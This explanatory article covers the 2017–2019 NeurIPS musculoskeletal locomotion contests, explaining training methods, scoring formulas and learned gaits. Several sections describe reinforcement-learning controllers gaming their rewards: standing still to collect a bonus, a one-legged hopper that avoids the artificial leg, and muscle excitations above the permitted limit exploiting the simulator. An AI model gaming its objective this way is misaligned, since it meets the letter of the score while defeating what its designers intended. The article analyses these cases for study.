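Pavlov and colleagues found that their controller sometimes excited the muscles of only one leg, while the other leg followed along. To correct this, they used the body's symmetry rather than a reward. If exciting the left leg's muscles in some position moves the body forward, then exciting the same muscles of the right leg in the mirrored position must have the mirrored result. Swapping left and right in both the observation and the action therefore produces a second valid step from every recorded one, without further simulation.

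During training, the program sampled past steps from DDPG's replay buffer, added a mirrored copy of each, and trained on both. This doubled the data and made it hard for the controller to keep relying on one leg, because each example in which only the left leg worked was paired with one in which only the right leg did.

To measure what mirroring contributed, Pavlov and colleagues removed one addition at a time from their full method and recorded the best reward each version reached. The other additions were parameter noise and layer normalisation. Parameter noise randomly changes the network's weights, so that the body tries a consistently different way of moving instead of twitching. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range. All the tests used courses with three balls, and muscle strength was random.

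| Version | 8 threads | 20 threads |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.25 | 38.46 |
| Without mirroring | 25.57 | 30.90 |
| Without parameter noise | 25.29 | 31.91 |
| Without layer normalisation | 0.39 | 23.58 |

On 20 threads, mirroring added 7.6 metres, raising the best result from 30.90 to 38.46. Going from 8 threads to 20 improved the full method by about as much, 7.2 metres. One thread was used for training and one for testing, so this step tripled the number of simulating threads from 6 to 18. Each number is a version's best result, not an average over many training runs, so small differences are unreliable. For example, the versions without mirroring and without parameter noise swap ranks between the two columns. But the gain from mirroring on 20 threads is too large to dismiss in that way, and mirroring helped on 8 threads too.

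A replication in *learning to run* (2019) supports reason8's method as a whole. Plain DDPG gave unsatisfactory results, but a controller trained with reason8's approach ran more than 30 metres.

Adding mirrored data helps only against asymmetric gaits. Hopping on both feet and standing still are unchanged when left and right are swapped, so the mirrored data cannot discourage either.

### Falls

A fast body was likely to trip. The second-place team, from the Chinese AI company Megvii, counted 25 falls in 100 runs with an ordinary DDPG controller. Megvii then built an actor-critic ensemble by training several copies of DDPG's two networks, the actor that chooses the excitations and the critic that predicts the reward. At every decision, each actor proposed an action, the critics rated the proposals, and the body carried out the highest-rated one. The falls dropped from 25 to 7 and then to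 4 as the ensemble grew, according to the teams' accounts that Kidziński and colleagues collected.

The ensemble removes occasional bad actions without changing the gait itself. A single actor sometimes chooses an action that makes a fall unavoidable a few steps later. Several actors are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment, and the critics can reject the bad actions. The extra network calculations during the run take little compute compared with the simulation.

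The deepsense.ai team used one network to keep the body running and a second, larger one that learned to adjust the first network's commands so that the body avoided the balls placed as obstacles. The team calls this policy blending, and *Learning to run* reports that it worked better than the usual method, in which a new network learns to copy an old one. With ten balls on the course, the finished controller fell in fewer than 8 per cent of trials, and in fewer than 0.5 per cent when it ran about 20 per cent slower.

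The faster version was the better choice under the competition's scoring. Even if each of those falls had happened at the start of the run, the faster controller would have lost 8 per cent of its expected distance, while the slower one covered 20 per cent less distance in every run. One of the organisers' stated purposes was to predict how a patient will walk, and a clinician with that aim would be more interested in the slower version, which falls once in 200 attempts.

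### Muscles fully on or fully off

In one of the eight accounts, the trained network's outputs settled at 0 or 1, so the controller excited each muscle fully or not at all, although any value in between was allowed. This is expected from optimal control theory. When the only goal is to go as far as possible in a fixed time and effort isn't penalized, the best command for many systems is always at one of its limits.

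Several teams let the controller choose only from a fixed set of values for each muscle, which makes the search smaller. Eighteen muscles that are either on or off allow 262,144 combinations.

Activation lags behind excitation and smooths it, so a controller using all-or-nothing excitation can still hold a muscle's force near a middle level by switching the muscle on and off rapidly. Frame skipping makes this harder, because a muscle that stays on for 40 or 50 milliseconds is almost fully active by the end. People grade their muscle activity much more finely, which helps them because they get tired.

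### Gaming the score or getting stuck

Most of these gaits were local optima. The best evidence is that entrants improved them without changing the score or the physics. Mirrored data raised reason8's distance from 30.90 to 38.46 metres, and the knee reward made the deepsense.ai controller better at its task. The odd gaits were therefore slower alternatives to running, not loopholes, and training had stopped before reaching something better. Hopping would be harder to explain this way if it had won, but the strongest entries ran.

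The controller that stood still to collect its bonus exploited a rule that the entrants had written themselves. Standing still earned nothing in the official score, so this kind of specification gaming wastes training time but does not distort the ranking. Entrants notice it quickly because the training reward goes up while the distance does not.

One controller in the collected accounts used a ball as a stepping stone, as a person crossing rocky ground would use a rock. The organisers had put the balls there to make the ground uneven, so this would be a simulator exploit only if the ball gave back more energy than the foot had put into it. The contact model that Kidziński and colleagues describe absorbs some energy at each impact, so an accurate simulation should not allow that.

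Straining the joints would be the behaviour closest to gaming the official score, though it looks the least strange. Because of the mistake in λ, the fast runners could do it with almost no penalty. Whether they did is unknown, because the comparison with the 20 people covered angles and not ligament forces. The excessive hip movement is consistent with strained ligaments, but a body that cannot swing its legs outwards would also need it to clear the ground.

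## AI for Prosthetics, 2018: following a commanded velocity with an artificial leg

In the second round, the simulated body had an artificial right leg below the knee. The goal was now to follow a given speed and direction rather than to run as fast as possible. Both changed during the attempt, and the controller lost points whenever the body deviated from them. The organisers' account, *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, reports 425 teams and 4,575 submissions. The first round had drawn slightly more teams but fewer than half as many submissions.

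Kidziński called the 2017 contest "more of a proof of concept" and said the organisers now wanted to get closer to medical applications (Collins, 2018, *Virtual athletes compete to take on a medical challenge*, Stanford's medical school). He hoped the 2018 contest would help explain how people learn to move again after losing a limb.

### Why an artificial leg

Engineers who simulate assistive devices usually start from a person's recorded motion and compute the forces that produced it. The organisers objected that this method cannot predict how a wearer will adapt to a new device, because the device may change the motion itself. They wanted controllers that generate the motion, so that a designer could change the device and see how the gait changes. They also still wanted to test their conjecture that realistic muscles would produce realistic movement.

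The new body could move in three dimensions and had 14 degrees of freedom instead of nine. It could fall sideways, so the organisers gave each hip two more muscles, one that pulls the leg outwards and one that pulls it inwards, for a total of 22. The artificial leg replaced the right shin and foot and had no muscles or motor, so the organisers removed the three right-leg muscles that cross the ankle. This left 19 muscles, eleven in the left leg and eight in the right.

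A person's calf muscles push the body forward at the end of each step. The model could do this only with its left leg, so its right leg had to rely on the hip and knee. The asymmetry also undermined the mirroring trick that had helped the third-placed team in 2017, because a left step no longer had an exact mirror image on the right.

The observation grew from 41 numbers to 406 and now included the forces between the feet and the ground, whose absence one entrant had complained about in 2017. The organisers also lifted the ban on using recorded movement, "to greatly speed up learning process", according to GitHub. Few teams used recordings, and of the thirteen solutions in the organisers' account, only the seventh-placed entry used them successfully.

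### Two scoring rules

In Round 1, the body had to move straight ahead at 3 metres per second. The score added up, over as many as 1,000 steps of 10 milliseconds,

9 − |v − 3|²

where v is the horizontal velocity of the pelvis. An attempt ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres. A body that stood still earned 9 − 3² = 0 points per step, and a perfect run earned 9,000 in total.

The best 50 teams advanced to Round 2, where they submitted their controllers in containers, as in the 2017 Play-off, and the organisers averaged ten attempts. The score for each step was now

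10 − (v_x − w_x)² − (v_z − w_z)² − 0.001 · Σ a_i²

Here v_x and v_z are the pelvis's forward and sideways velocities, w_x and w_z are the commanded ones, and a_i is the activation of muscle i. The organisers added the last term, an effort penalty, to keep the locomotion "as natural as possible".

The command started at 1.25 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. At each change, the software added a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second to the speed and turned the direction by up to 22.5 degrees either way. The organisers report an average of 200 steps between changes but also about three changes per attempt, which would fit an interval of 300 better. The training code that PaddlePaddle (2018), the machine learning project of the Chinese company Baidu, published for the winning team uses 300. Its intervals vary by only about 17 steps, so the changes come close to steps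 300, 600 and 900. If the official software worked the same way, a controller could learn roughly when the command would change, though not what the new one would be.

### What the points were worth

The following amounts, calculated from the Round 2 formula, are the points a body would lose from a perfect 10,000 if the command stayed at 1.25 metres per second and the body did everything else perfectly.

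| Behaviour | Points lost |
|---|---|
| All 19 muscles fully active for ten seconds | 19 |
| A steady speed error of 0.14 metres per second | 20 |
| Half a second to reach walking speed, accelerating evenly | 26 |
| Standing still for ten seconds | 1,563 |
| Falling after five seconds | 5,000 |

The winning team, Firework from Baidu, scored 9,981, losing 19 points in all. The effort penalty for tensing every muscle as hard as possible throughout the attempt would also have been 19 points. No person could walk like that for long, but a controller could make up the loss by following the commanded speed 0.14 metres per second more closely. First and tenth place were 172 points apart, nine times the largest possible effort penalty.

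The velocity terms also rewarded a constant speed, but Lance Rane, who finished seventh, pointed out that the pelvis speeds up and slows down considerably within each normal stride. A stiff glide at constant speed would therefore score better than a relaxed walk. If a walker's pelvis speed swings smoothly between 0.2 metres per second above the command and 0.2 below it, the average squared error is 0.02. Over ten seconds the walker loses 20 points, which is again as much as the entire effort penalty could take away.

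Entries also lost points at the start, because the body began at rest while the commanded velocity was already 1.25 metres per second. With even acceleration, a start that takes n steps loses about 0.52 × n points, so Firework's start could have lasted at most 0.36 seconds even if the team had lost no points elsewhere. Many teams noticed this problem. The ninth-placed team estimated that its slow start lost it nearly 100 points, and the third-placed team, Jolly Roger, trained a separate controller for the first 50 steps. Much of the difference between good entries therefore came from the first second, which depends little on how a body walks once it is moving.

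Standing still had been worthless in Round 1 but was now a local optimum. A motionless body scored about 8,440, more than a perfect walker that fell after eight seconds. Several teams' controllers learned to stand still, so the teams changed the training reward. Mattias Ljungström, who finished fourth, multiplied the velocity penalty by eight and capped it at 12, so that a motionless body lost 2 points per step instead of gaining 8.4. He added only penalties to the reward, because in his trials controllers learned to collect any bonus instead of walking better.

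### Different gaits with similar rewards

Controllers that Firework trained from scratch to walk at a fixed low speed settled into various odd gaits. Some walked sideways like a crab, some moved with a bumping motion, and some dragged one leg. The team writes that these gaits were "nearly indistinguishable in the rewards". This is expected from the reward formula, because its velocity terms measure only the pelvis and its effort penalty is too small to separate one way of moving it from another.

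The gaits differed in stability. They could hold a steady speed reasonably well, but they transferred poorly to other speeds, and the body often fell when the command changed. A fall lowered the score far more than any other mistake. One fall halfway through one of the ten graded attempts reduced the final average by about 500 points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place.

Aditya Bhatt's controller averaged 9,912 in his own tests, which would have placed him fifth, but it stumbled on one difficult command in the ten official attempts and he finished eighth with 9,852. The sixth-placed team, from JetBrains Research, measured how falls affected the scores of different versions of its controller. Its first improved version fell in 36 per cent of 100 test attempts and scored 8,355. Reward shaping reduced the falls to 21 per cent and raised the score to 9,098, and averaging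 the outputs of several networks reduced the falls to 2 per cent and raised the score to 9,847.

### Firework's curriculum

Firework avoided the odd gaits through curriculum learning, in which a learner masters a series of tasks that lead up to the target task. Its tasks went from fast speeds to slow ones.

Firework first trained a controller to run as fast as possible, which it did in a reasonable, human-like way at more than 4 metres per second. The team then retrained this controller to walk at 1.25 metres per second. It fell far less often than controllers trained from scratch, but it still moved unnaturally and was not yet reliable. The team therefore lowered the speed gradually over a series of tasks, starting each with the controller trained on the previous one. The organisers' account mentions five tasks, while the instructions in Firework's *NeurIPS2018 AI for Prosthetics Challenge*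 list the fast run followed by 3.0, 2.0 and 1.25 metres per second. The final controller walked at 1.25 metres per second with small, natural-looking steps and rarely fell.

The team said it could not fully explain why training to run fast produces a better gait. One plausible reason is that odd gaits, such as a crab-like shuffle or a dragged leg, can manage a slow walk but not 4 metres per second. Another possible reason is that the running-stage reward in PaddlePaddle's code favoured alternating legs, whether or not the team intended it. At each time step, the reward was the forward movement of whichever shin had moved further, rather than that of the pelvis, minus small penalties for leaning backwards or sideways and for bending the knees the wrong way. When the legs alternate, one shin is nearly always swinging forward at up to twice the speed of the body, so an alternating runner could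 be rewarded for almost twice the distance it covered. A body that hopped on both feet would move its shins together and be rewarded only for the distance it covered.

In the fixed-speed stages, Firework also penalised the size of the muscle excitations, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Reducing this size below a floor brought no further gain, and the floor fell from 1.5 at 3 metres per second to 0.6 at 1.25. With 19 muscles, these floors are equivalent to exciting every muscle at about 34 and 14 per cent, so the penalty encouraged much lower excitations in the slow walker than in the runner.

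The next difficulty was that the walking controller had been trained on only one commanded velocity. Firework recorded it walking at 1.25 m/s, replaced the command in the recorded observations with random values, and trained the network to output the same actions. The controller then walked steadily at 1.25 m/s whatever the command was, so it no longer fell when the command changed. Firework could then train it to follow commands, starting from this stable gait.

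Firework did the remaining training with a multi-head version of DDPG. It had twelve actors and twelve critics instead of one of each, which shared their lower network layers and differed only in their last layers, or heads. All twelve started as copies of the walking controller. In the usual form of this method, one head controls a whole attempt and the heads train on different samples of the data, so they learn to choose different actions. The body then follows a consistent strategy within each attempt, but the strategy varies between attempts. Sharing the lower layers takes much less computation than training twelve separate networks.

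The training commands also differed from the official ones. Random changes rarely add up to a very slow or very fast command, so the code chose speeds evenly across the range that three changes could produce, from −0.25 to 2.75 metres per second. The controller held each action for four steps, but the code ended the hold early whenever the command changed so that the body could respond at once. Jolly Roger discovered only three days before the deadline that its controllers failed when the command had a large sideways component, and said it should have trained on such attempts more often.

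Firework's training reward also included its own effort penalty, which subtracted about 30 points per step when all 19 muscles were fully excited, compared with 0.019 in the official reward. Firework had also multiplied the velocity errors by 20, so relative to those errors, its penalty at full excitation was about 80 times the official one. The code suspended the penalty for the first 60 steps and for 60 steps after every change of command, when the body needed its strength to start or turn.

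Firework started the final training either from controllers trained with the curriculum or from scratch, and ran each version three times. The curriculum group scored higher and was more stable, while the other group ended up walking like crabs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of slowing down gradually, because the curriculum stages also included shaped rewards and human selection. Firework wrote in its instructions that it is crucial to choose "a sensible and natural gait visually" between stages, but acknowledged that people disagree about what a good gait is.

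Intel's team, which finished 16th, also started with a fast runner, its Round 1 controller, and trained it directly on the Round 2 task. The controller kept its bent knees and hurling movement, overshot slow commands and jerked at the waist, and its score stopped improving at 9,783. Starting from a fast run was evidently not enough, so Firework's intermediate speeds, effort penalty or choice of gait must have contributed to its better result.

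The finished entry consisted of four controllers, trained one after another for different parts of the attempt. The first was only for the first 60 steps. The entry fell 13 times in 5,000 test attempts. It averaged 9,980 points in the attempts it completed and 9,969 overall, so the attempts that ended in a fall averaged about 5,400.

### NNAISENSE's backward walker and hopper

NNAISENSE, the 2017 winner, won Round 1 and finished second in Round 2 with a score of 9,950. Its controller set each muscle's excitation to either 0 or 1, a restriction that had given the team better results in 2017. The team thought the restriction left fewer policies to search, made exploration more efficient, and made random choices more likely to keep a muscle switched on long enough to produce movement.

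The effort penalty grows with the square of the activation, which should discourage full excitation, but its weight of 0.001 was too small to outweigh these advantages. The controller held each choice for four steps during the first part of training and later made a new choice at every step.

As in 2017, the team used PPO and began with many parallel runs. After about 1,000 updates, it compared 50 of them and kept two that performed well and moved differently. Training took two weeks and 130,000 processor-hours, the most that any team in the top ten reported.

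Both of the gaits it kept were strange. The "Dancer" started forwards on its artificial leg, turned around in its first few steps and walked backwards for the rest of the attempt. The "Jumper" lifted its artificial leg at the start and hopped on the healthy one for the whole ten seconds, using the other for balance. NNAISENSE published the average points each gait lost:

| Gait | Score | Forward speed | Sideways speed | Effort |
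|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | 9,954.5 | 30.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Jumper | 9,949.0 | 32.3 | 12.9 | 5.8 |

The Dancer's effort penalty was 6.9, the same as for holding every muscle at 60 per cent activation for ten seconds. Although this way of walking was strenuous, the penalty was less than a quarter of the points the Dancer lost for errors in forward speed.

The team blamed the reward for these gaits, since people do not walk to keep a constant speed. Neither gait seems to exploit a fault in the simulated physics, and a person can walk backwards or hop on one leg. But the Jumper comes closer to specification gaming than the hoppers of 2017 did. The organisers wanted to learn how people adapt to an artificial leg and had added the effort penalty to keep the movement natural. A body that never puts its weight on the artificial leg can score well, but its gait shows nothing about walking on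 that leg.

### Crossed legs and sideways walking

Several other teams found that their controllers crossed the legs. The simulator did not check for collisions between the legs, so one could pass through the other. Controllers could have exploited this, but no team reported that crossed legs scored better. Jolly Roger assumed that crossing made its controller worse and removed it with a penalty. Jeremy Watson, who competed alone, penalised thighs that swung inwards, but the legs still crossed.

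The fifth-placed team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the most specific account of why such gaits fail. Its controller walked with scissor legs, each foot on the wrong side of the body, and became extremely brittle when the direction of the command changed substantially. The team subtracted reward in proportion to how far each foot had strayed across the midline. Early in training, its controller also obeyed the command while facing elsewhere, and the team added

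penalty = 1 − cos(angle between the pelvis's heading and the commanded direction)

This penalty is 0 when the body faces its direction of travel, 0.29 when it is 45 degrees off, 1 when it walks sideways and 2 when it walks backward. The team reasoned that if a controller follows a commanded turn without turning the pelvis, the error carries into the next turn. After two 22.5-degree turns in the same direction, the pelvis would be 45 degrees off, and after a third it would be 67.5 degrees off.

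The team's result supports this reasoning, although the team did not test the heading penalty by itself. Its controller scored 9,829 on the hardest of the ten official attempts, only 72 points below its average. The same penalty would have steered training away from NNAISENSE's Dancer, which finished ahead of the team's controller. Removing an odd gait makes a controller more robust only if that gait was fragile.

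### Muscles beyond full strength

Watson also described the clearest exploit of the round. His first controller had no limits on its outputs, and the simulator apparently accepted excitations above 1. An activation of 2 would make a muscle pull twice as hard as its model was meant to allow. The controller scored 9,790 and briefly entered the top ten.

Watson called this an unfair advantage and limited the outputs to the permitted range. The controller then trained poorly and he made no final submission, so the exploit did not affect the final ranking. An entrant could trigger it without trying, because an ordinary version of PPO produces unbounded outputs unless someone restricts them. Capping excitations at 1, as Firework's code did on its own side, would have easily blocked it.

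### What the changing commands selected for

Changing the commanded velocity penalized some odd gaits far more than the effort penalty could. Agents with crab-like, leg-dragging or scissoring gaits earned nearly full points at a steady speed but fell when they had to turn or change pace. A fall lost them thousands of points, while the effort penalty could never deduct more than 19.

But the commands rewarded stability and quick responses, which a body can achieve without walking like a person. The standard deviation of the Dancer's scores was only 6.7 points and the Jumper's was 15.1, so neither can have fallen often, if at all. The Jumper lost more points on sideways speed, though, which suggests that hopping made turning harder. NNAISENSE thought the Dancer turned around because walking backwards handled changes in the command more efficiently. If so, the changing commands encouraged an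 unnatural gait.

Firework's victory is not good evidence that natural walking scores better, either. Firework reports that a controller trained with the published steps, but without separate models for different parts of the attempt, scores around 9,960. That is about five points more than the Dancer, less than the Dancer's normal variation between attempts. Firework's walk looked natural largely because the team rewarded swinging shins, penalised effort far more heavily than the organisers did, and chose between gaits by eye.

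A heavier effort penalty would not necessarily have favoured human-like walking either. The hopping Jumper used less effort than the backward-walking Dancer, presumably because it used one leg much less. If neither gait had changed, an effort weight a little more than six times the official one would have put the Jumper ahead. Training under that weight might have produced other gaits, but penalising effort summed over all the muscles gives a controller no reason to use an artificial leg if it can manage without one.

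## Learn to Move, 2019: target velocity fields and a cost for each step

The organisers of the 2019 contest made steering the main difficulty. They replaced the previous year's artificial leg with an intact one and set target velocities that were harder to follow. Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation* that they dropped the artificial leg because the change from a planar body to a three-dimensional one had already proved hard in 2018. The contest, Learn to Move: Walk Around, ran from 6 June to 29 November and drew 323 teams and 1,448 submissions, fewer than in either earlier year. The 50 best teams from Round 1 could enter Round 2, where the organisers ranked each controller by its average score over five trials with different target velocities.

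### A map of target velocities

The body had the same seven rigid parts as in 2017, and its legs could also swing sideways at the hips, as in 2018. It had 22 muscles, 11 for each leg. No joint rotated about a vertical axis, so the body had to turn as a whole by pushing its feet against the ground.

In 2019 the velocity command depended on the body's position, whereas in 2018 it had changed at random moments, by at most 22.5 degrees. A target velocity field assigned a velocity to every point on the ground, and the pelvis was supposed to move at the velocity of the point beneath it. In Round 2 the field led to a goal, where the target velocity was zero. The body had to walk there and stay within 0.3 metres for 2 to 4 seconds, after which a new field led to a second goal. The winners, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, note in *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value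 Expansion* (2019) that a goal could lie in any direction, even behind the body.

A trial lasted up to 2,500 steps of 10 milliseconds, or 25 seconds, and ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres. *NeurIPS Learn to Move Competition* (2019), by the sixth-placed entrant, gives 5,000 steps, but the organisers and the two best teams give 2,500.

The controller received 97 numbers about the body and 242 about the field. The field numbers described a square map centred on the body, with 11 rows of 11 points half a metre apart, so it reached 2.5 metres in each direction. Dmitry Akimov, who finished third, passed all 242 numbers to his network, while the sixth-placed entrant condensed them to six. *Sample Efficient Ensemble Learning with Catalyst.RL* (Kolesnikov and Khrulkov, 2020) describes the method of the second-placed team, which kept only the two numbers for the arrow at the body's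 own position and found them sufficient. Entrants evidently did not need to plan a route from the map to score highly.

### The Round 2 score

Song and colleagues give a score with three sums, which can be written with their weights as

score = Σ (time steps) 0.1 + Σ (footsteps) (10·T − 3·D − E) + Σ (goals) 500

A body earned 0.1 points for every time step in which it stayed up, or 250 points over a full trial. Each footstep earned 10 points per second of its duration, which added up to another 250. The organisers tied this bonus to duration so that a controller would gain nothing by choosing many small steps over a few long ones, or the reverse. Each of the two goals was worth 500 points, so the maximum was 1,500.

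Two costs reduced the footstep bonus:

D = ‖ Σ (v_pelvis − v_target) · Δt ‖

E = Σ Σ_m a_m² · Δt

D and E are both sums over the time steps of one footstep, with Δt equal to 0.01 seconds. D is the distance in metres between where the pelvis ended up and where the target velocities would have carried it during that footstep. E is the effort, the sum of the squared activations a_m of all 22 muscles, which Song and colleagues describe as an approximation of muscle fatigue.

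The following amounts, calculated from this formula, are the points a body would lose from 1,500 if it did everything else perfectly.

| Behaviour | Points lost |
|---|---|
| A steady speed error of 0.2 metres per second | 15 |
| Every muscle at 20 per cent activation throughout | 22 |
| Missing the second goal | 500 |
| Every muscle fully active throughout | 550 |
| Falling halfway, with one goal reached | 750 |
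| Marching on the spot in a field of 1 metre per second | 1,075 |
| Standing without ever taking a footstep | 1,250 |

The effort penalty mattered more in 2019 than in 2018, when it could remove at most 19 points out of 10,000. In 2019, a fully tensed body lost 22 points a second and earned at most 20 for staying up and stepping, so its score fell every second unless it reached a goal. A moderately wasteful gait still lost few points, and two thirds of the points depended on walking to the goals and stopping there.

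The footstep term also reduced the reward for some of the strangest gaits of 2018. The sixth-placed entrant describes a new footstep as a switch between left and right foot contact. By that definition, a one-legged hopper like the 2018 Jumper would have earned no footstep bonus, although it could still have earned both goal bonuses. Walking backwards or sideways was not penalized in this way, because the score depended on the pelvis's velocity and not on the direction it faced.

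### Averaging over a footstep

The 2018 score compared the pelvis's velocity with the commanded velocity at each instant, which penalised the natural changes of speed within every step. The 2019 score averaged the error over each footstep, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Song and colleagues say they used the average so that speed could fluctuate naturally.

Suppose the target is 1.25 metres per second and a footstep lasts half a second. The pelvis moves at 1.05 metres per second in the first half of the footstep and at 1.45 in the second. It falls 5 centimetres behind and then catches up, so D is zero and there is no penalty. If the pelvis moved at a constant 1.05 metres per second, it would end the footstep 10 centimetres short and the penalty would be 0.3 points. Side-to-side sway also mostly cancels, because the pelvis moves towards the supporting leg and back.

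The drawback is that the reward arrives late and in lumps. Kolesnikov and Khrulkov point out that a controller received the footstep reward only when it completed a footstep, which an untrained body rarely does. They therefore trained with an additional reward at every moment:

max(1 − A² · ‖v_pelvis − v_target‖², 0)

where A is the reciprocal of the largest possible velocity difference. Akimov added a training penalty that also summed the size of the error at every moment. Both additions penalised the natural fluctuations that the organisers had just stopped penalising. The official score may have been friendlier to human walking than the rewards on which the second- and third-placed controllers learned.

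### The debate over the score

According to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page, the organisers published the Round 2 reward function on 6 October, eight days before the round was due to begin. Seungmoon Song, the Stanford researcher who answered most questions on the contest's forum, opened a thread there to collect concerns, hoping the discussion would "help us to set a good reward by Oct 14". The forum's topic list shows only one post in the thread, Song's own.

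The most substantial criticism came in a GitHub issue titled *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?* The entrant who opened it, luckeciano, argued that a controller could exploit the reward without walking. A controller earned points for staying up and for the duration of its footsteps, so it could step on the spot, or make one footstep that lasted the whole trial, and lose few points for effort or velocity.

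Part of luckeciano's argument was a mistaken claim that the target velocity at the starting position was zero, which the entrant withdrew when Song asked for details. But luckeciano had also tested the idea with a controller that took a single footstep. It earned 47 points and lost only about 10 of them to effort and velocity error. luckeciano warned that top submissions might not walk at all and proposed changing the weights or adding a term that encouraged movement. Song thanked the entrant for the clarification and the suggestion.

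luckeciano seems to have analysed the Round 1 version, which had no goal bonuses. If the other weights were the same as in Round 2, a perfect walker could earn 200 points in a ten-second Round 1 trial, and a body marching on the spot in a field of 1 metre per second would earn 170, minus a penalty for effort. Akimov's trained walker reached about 165 in Round 1. On these figures the loophole was serious, because a controller that ignored the field could score almost as well as one that followed it.

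The 500-point goal bonuses in Round 2 largely solved this problem. A body that stayed at its starting point could now earn at most about a third of the maximum score. The bonuses are consistent with luckeciano's proposal, but neither the GitHub exchange nor the organisers' paper shows that it prompted them.

Another user of the software noted a related problem. The developers had disabled a line in the reward code that set a variable for the footstep bonus, although later code was meant to use that variable. The user warned that restoring the line alone might produce a controller that stood still, but did not report seeing this happen. They suggested also changing the conditions for success.

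The organisers also corrected the software during the contest, releasing a new version on 9 August that fixed the success reward. Submissions for Round 2 opened on 18 October with version 3.0.9, and version 3.0.11 followed two days later. According to AIcrowd's page, every submission would be evaluated again under the last version.

### Lower scores on the server

During Round 1, some controllers that walked well on their creators' computers fell almost immediately on the organisers' server. In the forum thread *Questions about evaluation set up*, luisenp had asked at the outset which conditions would differ. Song answered that the server would use the same environment and vary only the target velocity fields.

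In the same thread, an entrant called andrey_zubkov reported scoring more than 100 points at home but 5 on the server, where every attempt lasted exactly 52 steps. Song recognised that the body had fallen after 0.52 seconds, and 52 steps at 0.1 points each come to about 5. Song suggested that the muscles might start in a slightly different state on the server and advised making the controller robust enough to handle the difference.

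andrey_zubkov then found a mistake of his own making. The server supplied the observations in a different order, and his program had not allowed for it, so his controller was reading the wrong numbers. Correcting the order raised the server score to only about 20, compared with 140 to 150 at home. He attributed the rest of the gap to the initial state of the muscles.

The explanation is plausible because activation lags behind excitation. A controller always trained from the same starting activations learns only one first step. If the muscles start tenser or slacker, the body begins to topple before new excitations can take full effect, and the controller has not been trained to recover. Random starting states in training would have guarded against this overfitting.

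Muscle states may not have been the only cause. Other entrants had the same trouble, and one reported in the thread *Different reward on local and remote environments* that they scored more than 100 points locally and about 14 on the server. Song acknowledged that the server might have differed in other ways and promised consistent environments for Round 2. The organisers then accepted only Docker containers, as they had in the final phases of 2017 and 2018.

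### Baidu's walker

Baidu's team, PARL, won with 1,490 points, 143 ahead of the runner-up. Zhou and colleagues began with the curriculum that had won the 2018 round for Baidu, training the body to run fast and then slowing it to a walk. They did this because a body trained to walk slowly from the start learned to jump or stagger. Song and colleagues also think the curriculum works because few gaits are possible at high speed.

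As in 2018, the team then copied the walker into a network that also received target velocities, and trained it to follow them. The team added the effort penalty only after the controller had learned to move, because a large penalty made the body less flexible and more likely to fall. The team thinks an early penalty stops the controller from trying enough movements to discover an efficient gait.

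The final controller used little muscle activity. It averaged 1,489.54 points over 5,000 trials on the team's own computers, a loss of about 10.5. Even if the entire loss came from effort, under the published formula that effort would equal holding every muscle at about 14 per cent activation.

PARL's main technical addition was meant to reduce falls. The team started from DDPG, whose critic predicts rewards unreliably in this task because the rewards depend on target velocities at places the body has not yet reached. A critic that overestimates rewards can lead the body into risky movements.

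The team's method, Risk Averse Value Expansion (RAVE), also trains several networks to imitate the simulator. They predict the next state of the body, the reward, and whether the trial will end. From any state, the program can then imagine a few steps ahead in many slightly different ways and obtain a set of estimates instead of one. It trains the critic on a cautious summary of them:

estimate = mean − α · standard deviation

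Suppose α is 1.5. A lunge is predicted to earn 100 points on average with a standard deviation of 20, and a careful step 95 with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting 1.5 standard deviations leaves 70 for the lunge and 92 for the step, so the controller learns to prefer the step. A cautious learner explores too little, so RAVE keeps α near zero while the imitation networks still predict badly and raises it as they improve.

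The body fell in 1.3 per cent of trials with RAVE and in 15 per cent with an alternative controller, which used DDPG and had several critics vote on each action. Megvii had used such voting to reduce falls in 2017. Zhou and colleagues do not describe how closely the two training runs matched in other respects, so RAVE may not explain the whole difference, but it also had the lowest rate of falls in their tests on the 2017 task.

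The low fall rate matters because a fall could lower a trial's score by hundreds of points. If every fall happened halfway through a trial with one goal reached, a 15 per cent rate would lower the average by 112 points and a 1.3 per cent rate by about 10. PARL's average loss of 10.5 points also included penalties for effort and velocity errors, so most of its falls must have happened later, probably after the body had earned both bonuses.

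PARL's body turned to face the goal, then walked forwards with what Song and colleagues call a relatively natural gait. It could start from standing, turn 180 degrees in one step, walk at the commanded speed, and stop. The turn surprised the organisers, who knew of no earlier muscle-driven model that had turned so fast without a joint for twisting. They say it resembles a step turn, in which a person pushes off with the outer foot, rather than a spin turn, in which the person pivots on the inner foot. They had not yet compared it with measurements of people turning.

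### Sideways towards the goal

The controllers in second and third place, with 1,347 and 1,304 points, often side-stepped towards the goal without first turning to face it. Song and colleagues consider these gaits less like human movement than PARL's and describe such behaviour as a local optimum, since walking forwards is more efficient and agile. The score did little to discourage side-stepping, because a controller that matched the target velocities while moving sideways lost no points for velocity and reached the same goals.

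The side-stepping gait is unnatural, but it is not an exploit, because side steps are physically possible and the body followed the field and stopped, as the organisers had asked. The side steps probably did not directly cause much of the 143-point gap. Missing a single goal in one of the five trials lowers the average by 100 points, far more than a moderately inefficient gait does.

Kolesnikov, who had been on the third-placed team in 2017, and Khrulkov used TD3, a variant of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. They trained several controllers in parallel, giving them different numbers of past observations, from 1 to 12. All of them learned from one shared store of experience, which was valuable because the simulator produced only about one observation per second. In the finished entry, they used the critics to choose among the controllers' proposed actions,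 as in Megvii's ensemble. Their ensemble passed 1,000 points after six hours on 40 processor threads, so it was already reaching both goals in at least some trials.

The simulator still let one leg pass through the other, and the second- and third-placed teams both had bodies that crossed their legs early in training. Both teams corrected this with the same penalty, computed from three lines from the pelvis to the head, the left foot and the right foot. These lines span a box whose signed volume changes sign when the feet swap sides, and the controller lost reward when the sign was wrong. Kolesnikov and Khrulkov write that they assumed crossing led to worse policies, but they did not test this, and nobody reported gaining points by crossing the legs.

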